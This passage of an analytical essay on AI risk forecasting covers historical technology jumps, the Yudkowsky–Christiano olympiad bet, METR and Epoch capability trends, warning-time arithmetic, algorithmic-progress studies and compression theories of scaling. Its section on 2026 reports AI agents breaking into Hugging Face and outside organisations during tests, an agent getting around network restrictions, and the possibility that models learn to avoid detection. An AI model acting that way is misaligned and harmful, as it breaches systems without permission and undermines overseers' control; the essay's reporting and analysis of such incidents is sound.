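### Jumps in earlier technologies

Both men argued from the history of technology, and the research group AI Impacts has tried to count the cases. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it arrives. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

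The researchers examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, particle accelerators and explosives. Twenty contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, though the earlier trend was often too irregular to show that the jump clearly broke from it. Twelve contained a clear jump of more than a century of progress, and ten events caused all of these larger jumps. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common in technology generally.

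*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. In one, explosives had improved about fourfold per unit of weight over roughly a thousand years before nuclear weapons brought a sudden improvement of about two-thousandfold. That case involved newly discovered physics, enormous spending and a critical-mass threshold.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is more instructive for AI. Planes were no faster than ocean liners in 1903, and their speed and range then improved steadily. But they couldn't set a record for crossing the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When it did, in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liners, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record on a single day. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missile, and adds that someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly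 have predicted the jump. They would have needed to know which distance mattered, and forecasters of dangerous AI abilities usually don't know the equivalent threshold.

Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the curve it is compared with. The steamship Great Eastern was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were growing along a hyperbola, which fitted the earlier data better.

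The survey found no ten-year jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none from AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition, though it had only two years of earlier results for comparison. These findings support Christiano, but the ten-year cutoff is too coarse for the current pace of AI. On a measure that doubles every four months, ten years is 30 doublings, or a billionfold improvement. A model could be two years ahead of the trend, a 64-fold lead, and still fall below the cutoff.

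### The olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on that would resolve before the end of the world. Yudkowsky named some events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than his own, such as world output doubling in four years or a $10 trillion training run, but neither was likely to happen soon. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

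Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records his and Yudkowsky's forecasts. Christiano gave less than 8% to an AI winning a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and 4% to one solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave more than 16% to gold. They agreed that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, because he had given it twice the probability (log₂(16/8) = 1). If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit (log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13).

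In July 2025 olympiad coordinators graded the answers of a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model and gave it 35 out of 42. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five of the six problems in ordinary mathematical language, within the 4.5-hour limit for each session. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that OpenAI's model got the same score and that both failed on problem 6. Christiano's rules usually count problem 6 as the hardest, so his 4% forecast did not fail in the same way. A comment under his post reports that a prediction market on the gold medal resolved to yes, and that he confirmed the result.

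Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also said that the bet tested trend extrapolation very little, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had worked on the problem. The scores don't look abrupt. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, a silver medal, though experts had to translate the problems into formal languages and the computation took two to three days. Reaching gold a year later took one more problem. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but fast progress can still be continuous. His error still matters for warning time, because people who underestimate the speed of progress will overestimate how long they have.

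### Recent trends and their scales

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. That is 5.9 doublings in 29 months. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, another 1.7 doublings in six months.

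On a logarithmic scale, the horizon has climbed fairly steadily, and the climb has become steeper. In hours, the growth looks explosive, because the horizon grew by about three and a half hours between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and by more than eight in the next six months. In March 2026 METR fixed a modelling error that had inflated recent values by up to a quarter, which is only a third of a doubling. The bigger problem is that METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. A jump above that level could therefore go unmeasured.

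The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score went from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The index rises smoothly on its own scale, with a bend in 2024 and no obvious jump. But because it averages many tests, it can hide jumps in individual abilities.

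Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, looks much more abrupt. When the set launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Between the two results, Epoch corrected the set and cut it to 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The two percentages are therefore not strictly comparable, and some of the rise may come from the corrections, since a correct solution gets no credit when the official answer is wrong.

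Even this rise need not involve a jump. The odds of success rose about 770-fold, from about 1:19 to about 41:1, and steady growth of 61% a month would produce that increase. The score would pass 50% after a little over six months and then flatten near 100%. Checking whether that happened would require results from the months in between. Scores on tests that run from 0 to 100% usually seem to change suddenly around the middle and are uninformative near both ends, and all-or-nothing scoring sharpens the effect.

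Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, disputes Yudkowsky's old prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of his book with Soares, she says that models have spent plenty of time in that range. The trends support her on this, but they do not show that the same will hold above human level, where AI systems might do most of the work of improving AI.

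### How much time a smooth curve leaves

If the curve is smooth, warning time depends on three numbers: the level at which people notice the danger, the level at which great harm becomes possible, and the doubling time. On METR's measure,

warning time = log₂(harmful horizon ÷ horizon at first sign) × doubling time.

Suppose that people recognise a dangerous ability when models can do 8-hour tasks, and that serious harm requires 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work. Task length would have to double about 4.4 times to get from the first point to the second. METR found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and 89 days for the models since 2024. Later estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, are around four months.

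| Harm becomes possible at | Doublings from 8 hours | Seven months a doubling | Four months a doubling | 89 days a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a week's work) | 2.3 | 16 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 167 hours (a month's work) | 4.4 | 31 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year's work) | 8.0 | 56 months | 32 months | 23 months |

Every entry assumes perfectly smooth growth, yet the warning times range from seven months to almost five years. None of the harmful horizons is based on evidence. A harmful task might need more than 50% reliability, or much less if an attacker can try repeatedly. The warning period may already have started, because models have passed the 8-hour horizon. Going from 16 hours to a month's work takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at four months per doubling.

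A steeper trend also shortens the warning, even without a jump. Grace found that a new family of superconductors in the 1980s raised the rate of progress from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four halfway through the 31 months, the remaining 15 or so become about nine, and people may need several new models to be sure that the trend has changed.

Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, humanity will have more than one attempt at making powerful AI safe. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that it gets only one depends on a sudden takeoff, but Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not. The calculation partly supports her. If noticing a fault, finding its cause and fixing it takes six months, then 31 months allow five attempts and 13 months allow two. But those attempts are on weaker systems, so they help only if the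 lessons carry over to stronger ones, and a smooth horizon curve does not show whether they will.

Christiano's version of a discontinuity would be a year in which world output doubled without an earlier four-year doubling. People would recognize it far too late to use it as a warning. AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years ahead of the trend, which is more practical if the cutoff is shorter than ten years. For warning time, the relevant jump is one that takes models from the first sign to the harmful level in a single release. In the example, the new model's horizon would have to be 21 times its predecessor's. The horizon grew by a factor of about three from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, with other models in between. If horizons double every four months, a model with four times the horizon predicted by the trend would be eight months early, which would use up almost half of an 18-month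 warning.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In these cases the systems used a dangerous ability on real targets without permission, so nobody had to infer it from a trend curve.

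In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September report *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around its network restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported soon afterwards that the company had shelved the public release of the next version.

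So companies received warnings and heeded them, at least for a while. The main pauses of the summer lasted weeks, a short time compared with the warnings in the table, and an agent escaped its limits again less than a month after the largest run restarted. Anthropic disclosed its incidents more than three months after the earliest one, and nobody can act on a warning before recognising it. Government action was weaker. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

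In 2021, Yudkowsky predicted that society would not respond to alarming AI the way people worried about AI would, citing the slow building of vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic. The pauses are a stronger response than that comparison suggests, though it is too early to know whether the latest one will lead to lasting changes. Given his argument about concealment, fewer incidents after a pause could mean either that developers have fixed the problem or that newer models are better at avoiding detection. Incident counts cannot distinguish the two, and developers who don't understand their models' internal computations have few other ways to tell.

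## Compute or new ideas: studies that divide up the progress since 2017

METR's time horizons and Epoch's index measure how fast AI systems have improved, but not how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. The split matters for judging how imminent the risk is, because compute is much easier to forecast than new ideas.

Researchers compare ideas with compute by measuring how much compute the ideas save. If a new method reaches the same score with half the compute, its efficiency gain is twofold, equivalent to doubling the training compute. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A developer with 5 times the compute and methods 3 times as efficient has 15 times the effective compute.

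Researchers estimate the efficiency gain in two ways. An accounting study collects results from models of different years and works out how much the compute needed to reach a fixed score has fallen over time. An ablation study trains models with and without a particular innovation, keeping everything else the same, and measures how much compute the innovation saves.

### Progress as a remainder

The best-known accounting study is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered published and new results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on an older standard collection of text. They then fitted a version of Hoffmann's scaling law in which developers get more out of each parameter and each token every year:

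*L* = *A* / (*N* × *g*ᵗ)^α + *B* / (*D* × *h*ᵗ)^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *t* the number of years elapsed. The yearly improvements are *g* for parameters and *h* for text. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. Compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the yearly gain in compute efficiency is *g* × *h*.

In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this rate makes methods about 22,000 times more efficient. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute accounted for about 58% of that growth.

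Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor had lowered the models' prediction error, averaging over every order in which the factors could have been added. Larger models and more text accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on which models they compared. The share was 81% between a 2012 neural network and GPT-3, and 93% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

These studies measured compute and inferred the contribution of everything else from the progress that compute didn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth that more labour and capital can't explain. The remainder includes anything that improved over the period, such as the quality of the training text. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, which makes their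 effects hard to separate statistically. Ho and colleagues warn that they did not observe a gain as large as 22,000-fold anywhere in their data.

### Why the estimates run from 3-fold to 16-fold a year

Anson Ho later collected the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His 2024 study and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) both give a gain of about 3-fold a year. A 2025 study by Ho and others gives 6-fold, and Scher (2025) gives a median of 16-fold. The error bars are very wide, and with updated data the 95% interval for the 2024 study runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

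The studies measure different things. The 2024 study counts only pretraining and judges models by how well they predict text. The others mostly use benchmark scores, which also rise when developers improve post-training or choose training data that resembles the tests. Post-training compute is rarely public, so these studies include some of the gains from it without properly counting the compute itself.

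Scher chooses a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measures how fast the required compute fell. Few models are available, so odd cases can dominate the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, the total gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

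Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, also inflates the figures, because researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

Ho's statistical model assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given date, which he now calls clearly false. Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

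These numbers determine how much of the growth in effective compute comes from compute itself. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for the most demanding models, and efficiency grows *e*-fold, then

compute's share = log 5 ÷ (log 5 + log *e*).

The last column of the table below covers a scenario in which a dangerous level is two years away on current trends, but compute stops growing while efficiency keeps improving.

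| Efficiency gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Compute's share | Years to the dangerous level if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 study, text prediction | 59% | 4.9 |
| 6-fold | Ho's 2025 study, mostly benchmarks | 47% | 3.8 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 41% | 3.4 |
| 16-fold | Scher's median, benchmarks | 37% | 3.2 |

A high estimate of algorithmic progress therefore makes the case for imminence less dependent on chips and money. Even with the lowest estimate in the table, the delay is less than three years, so a date originally two years away would still be less than five years away. But the calculation assumes that either compute or efficiency can keep growing when the other stops, and ablation studies give reason to doubt this.

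### Removing ideas one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a small modern transformer and changed one component at a time, such as how it marks each word's position or the procedure that updates its parameters. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss.

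Most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes combined made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that led language modelling before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the changes partly duplicated one another. Even with generous estimates for changes they didn't test, including better data, the total gain was less than a hundredfold.

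They found most of the missing gain by training both designs at several sizes. At a fairly high loss, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower loss, which takes larger runs, it needed 29 times less. The transformer's scaling curve is steeper, so its advantage grows with the size of the run. If the old method's loss falls with an exponent of size *k*₁ and the new method's with *k*₂, the efficiency gain is proportional to

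*C*^(1 − *k*₁/*k*₂),

where *C* is the compute that the old method uses. With equal exponents the gain is the same at every scale. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, it grows tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that size, moving from LSTMs to early transformers improved compute efficiency 352-fold. Switching from Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute between model size and text to Hoffmann's improved it another 3.7-fold, and all the other innovations together improved it only 2.6-fold. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on the amount of compute, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

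Much of the threefold yearly gain in the accounting studies may therefore come from one 2017 idea becoming more valuable as developers spent more, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. In the table's scenario, where compute stops growing, efficiency gains from that source would stop too. The 2.6-fold gain that does not depend on scale comes to about 9% a year over 11 years.

The measured rate also depends on which old model is the baseline. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of such models, trained with ever more compute, grows about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage. A trend measured from an old baseline can therefore continue indefinitely even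 if developers use only methods they already have.

However, Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, since few people have tried to scale them. Their finding that the two scale-dependent changes dominate still held when they raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25%.

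### Better text

Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han ran experiments on training data, in September 2026 for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

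At the largest size, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe helped only as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The 2019 text was a small set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 text came from a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

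Together, the new text and recipe brought a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is far less than the 44-fold suggested by multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold. With compute growing fivefold a year, compute would account for 78% of the progress, although Patel and Han's runs were too small to show gains that appear only at larger scale.

They caution against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Larger training runs tend to fail because updates to the parameters grow out of control or the chips run out of memory. Much of the research on models has removed such obstacles and made more compute usable, which efficiency tests on small models can't detect. They also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

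Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that it is misleading to call all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress". The distinction matters for timing because data and model designs improve in different ways. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same public web archive, and filtering a fixed archive can only improve the data so far. But people find better filters mostly by trying many and measuring the results, which takes compute and patience more than rare insight.

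### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since late 2024, the largest gains have come from reinforcement learning in post-training and from letting models write more intermediate steps. Until then, developers had typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The new techniques let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance.

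Epoch supposes that GPT-4.5 had $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would perform as well. Epoch thinks this is why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time, data and compute for experiments to apply the techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Earlier versions of GPT had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before. The AI news outlet Transformer calculates in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to stay on that path.

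Training compute for the best models of this period therefore did not grow fivefold a year. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, so their compute grew at most about 1.55-fold a year. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year over the same period, compute supplied only about 16% of the combined growth. This leaves out the compute that users pay for when a model writes long answers and the compute that developers use for experiments. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

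Epoch expected training compute to start growing again, because post-training can be scaled up with little added compute only while it is small. If post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, as one estimate suggests, it would go from a hundredth of pretraining compute to matching it within eight months.

Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same fact. A paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares two ways of improving a model, more reinforcement learning (RL) and more compute per answer. Matching the gain from 100 times more compute per answer took about 10,000 times more RL compute. The evidence includes OpenAI's published charts of scores on a mathematics competition for American school students. According to *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the scores of o1 and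 o3 from about 26% to 88%.

Scaling up reinforcement learning eventually becomes unaffordable. In Epoch's illustrative budget, ten times more of it raises its cost from $2 million to $20 million and adds about 9% to the total, but 10,000 times more raises its cost to $20 billion. Ord concludes that future gains will have to come mostly from longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model, and that this "lengthens timelines".

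Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on how RL scales are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Taken literally, the exchange rate would also mean that an old model could match a new one by writing for 100 times as long. Ord's own explanation rules this out, because he thinks RL mainly teaches models to make good use of longer answers. RL and inference compute are therefore partly complements, and a ratio between them can't show how much they would improve models when used together.

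If Ord is right, a dangerous ability will at first be expensive per attempt, which would limit how many people could use it and how often. That limit would not last long if Epoch is right about falling costs. The time horizons reported since Ord's essay show no slowdown, but his argument is about what happens once RL is no longer cheap.

### A return to research

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and that now it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company has raised $3 billion and can't outspend the largest developers.

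Others partly agree. An article in Transformer quotes Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as saying there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. But the same article reports little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Epoch's index has kept rising at about the same pace since Sutskever spoke, so a return to research, if there has been one, has not yet slowed progress.

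Hassabis's estimate implies roughly even odds that AGI is imminent. If no big idea is missing, the trend in effective compute gives a rough date, but if one or two are missing, the date depends on when someone finds them. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, an earlier big idea, cut the compute needed about 7-fold (interval 3-fold to 46-fold), and that older designs can do better at small scale. A future idea could likewise look unimpressive in early tests and matter only once somebody trains a large model with it.

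Sara Hooker goes further than Sutskever in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. She finds the same pattern in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

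These comparisons show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the 8-billion-parameter version took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than twice the compute of GPT-3, which has 22 times as many parameters. Some of the gains that seem to come from new ideas therefore come from using more compute to train on more text, instead of to train more parameters.

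In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker asked whether bigger is always better, because some AI rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in two years, and a fixed threshold will no longer cover it. Smaller groups would then be closer to building dangerous AI even if the leading companies slowed down.

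### Ideas that need compute

Compute and ideas may not be separable, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, not for final training runs or serving users. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues infer that a shortage of compute would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

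In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives a reason to expect discoveries to slow down even if compute doesn't. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of components on a chip kept doubling on schedule, but research productivity in the industry fell 18-fold, so companies had to spend far more on research. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

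Ho and colleagues found no slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer. This is compatible with Thorstad's argument, because the effort going into AI research grew enormously over the same period. But the chip example shows how slowly research productivity can decline. An 18-fold fall over 43 years is about 7% a year, while OpenAI's research spending rose by about 80% in one year. Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which requires very fast growth for a long time. His argument is much weaker against the claim that AI will become dangerous within a few years, because growing budgets could offset the decline for that long.

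AI systems may now be adding to the research effort. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours. When Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on unpublished research questions in July 2026, the agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

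Whether this could make progress accelerate depends on what Ho calls the returns to research. If doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, then progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below. With *r* at 1.5, doubling the research multiplies efficiency by 2.8, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. With *r* at 0.5, it multiplies efficiency by only 1.4. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks they are too low because they assume efficiency grows only threefold a year, but too high because they credit researchers with gains that came from scaling up the transformer.

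*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as there is training compute to use them. Automated researchers could then greatly improve methods and still have to wait for chips. Better data might avoid some of this delay. Patel and Han mention Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much past progress on data looks like something automated researchers could test themselves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow the feedback loop of AI improving AI but not stop it.

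Ho leans towards thinking that compute shortages will prevent a runaway acceleration, but he gives roughly a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year once AI can do the research. That would be five years of progress at the current rate, which he estimates at 10-fold a year, and a date forecast from today's trends would be far too late.

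## Compression and interpolation: theories of what scaled models learn

The forecasts in the AI risk case come from extending measured curves. Someone who knew why loss falls as a power law, and what a model learns as loss falls, could judge whether the curves will continue and whether dangerous abilities lie further along them. There are several theories, and they differ on what a larger model gains.

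### Prediction as compression

A good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it. If a sender and a receiver have copies of the same language model, the sender only has to transmit what the model failed to predict. A word to which the model gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is also the formula for the model's loss on that word. Three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A better model that gave each of them a probability of 1/2 would need 3 bits, and an untrained one that gave equal probability to 50,000 words would need about 47.

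*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) uses the text "AIXI" to explain arithmetic coding, the standard way to compress text with a predictive model. The encoder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible letters in proportion to their probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the range narrows to 0–0.45. After A, it gives I a probability of 0.6, so the range narrows to 0.09–0.36, which is 0.6 times as wide. After the last letter, the encoder sends a short binary fraction that identifies the remaining range, here 0101010. The receiver runs the same model to decode the letters. Likely texts leave wide ranges, which take few digits to identify.

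Delétang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, used language models as compressors. Chinchilla reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, against 32.3% for gzip. Although it had trained on text, it also reduced images to 48.0% and recorded speech to 21.0%, according to the paper's results table. The abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%. Both sets of figures are better than those of PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%), which were designed for images and sound. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, reduced Wikipedia to 17% but more than doubled the size of the images. So the large model had learned something about finding patterns that applied beyond English.

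These figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so if the sender had to include them, the "compressed" gigabyte would be 140 times larger than the original. For any amount of text there is a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bytes than they save. Chinchilla's training text was about 5.6 trillion bytes at four characters a token, or 40 times the size of its weights, so the weights can't store all of it word for word. They must encode shorter descriptions of the text, leave some of it out, or both.

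### Whether the last bits require understanding

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argues that a model can remove the last fractions of a bit of prediction error only by understanding what it reads. A random predictor needs 8 bits per character. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers that to about 5, learning which words exist to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together to just under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense, and further gains are tiny.

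One of Gwern's examples is a sentence in which Janelle eats some ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. A model that gives each pronoun a 50% chance loses one bit compared with a model that is certain of the right one. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character. A model that predicts that ice cream in a freezer will "melt" rather than "freeze" also loses very little on average. Gwern claims that the gap between models and people consists of cases like these, which depend on cause and effect, on who is alive or dead, or on what each guest at a dinner is plotting.

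Addition illustrates his point that networks learn rules when the data are too varied to memorise. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take. But it can't store every sum on the internet, so with enough text the general method becomes the more efficient way to predict.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang drew the opposite conclusion in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay that compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG discards detail, and the software that opens it fills the gaps with plausible guesses. Chiang argues that a language model similarly keeps the gist of what people wrote, and that its false statements are bad guesses about the missing details. Because it paraphrases, he argues, it appears to understand the text. If he is right, more compute lets a model reproduce its training text more accurately but adds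 nothing that wasn't in that text.

Gwern and Chiang agree on more than it seems. Delétang's compression is lossless because the sender transmits corrections. A chatbot answers without those corrections, so it has only the lossy record in its weights, as Chiang says. Chiang also accepted that the best way to compress arithmetic is to understand it, and he took GPT-3's mistakes on long sums as a sign that it didn't understand arithmetic. That evidence is much weaker now that language models trained further with reinforcement learning win olympiad medals.

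Gwern's argument is much stronger for perfect prediction than for prediction achievable with realistic resources. He acknowledges that understanding might take more text than exists, far larger models, or a different architecture. A model might also keep absorbing facts and surface detail, since learning a thousand obscure names can save as many bits as learning how pronouns work. On the question of imminence, nost's objection still applies, because the most valuable abilities would come at the end of the curve, where each improvement takes the most resources. On Chiang's view, scaled-up prediction could help someone misuse published knowledge, but it would never produce a system that outthinks people.

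### Filling the gaps between examples

Interpolation means estimating an unknown value from known values around it. If the temperature was 10 degrees at noon and 14 at two o'clock, 12 is a reasonable guess for one o'clock. Readings every half hour would allow better guesses without any theory of the weather. A network that works like this improves steadily as the gaps between its training examples shrink, without anyone having a new idea.

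Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, turn this into a formula for the scaling exponent. It depends on the data's intrinsic dimension *d*, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. A photograph of a clock may have a million pixels, but if only the time changes, one number describes it. The derivation has three steps:

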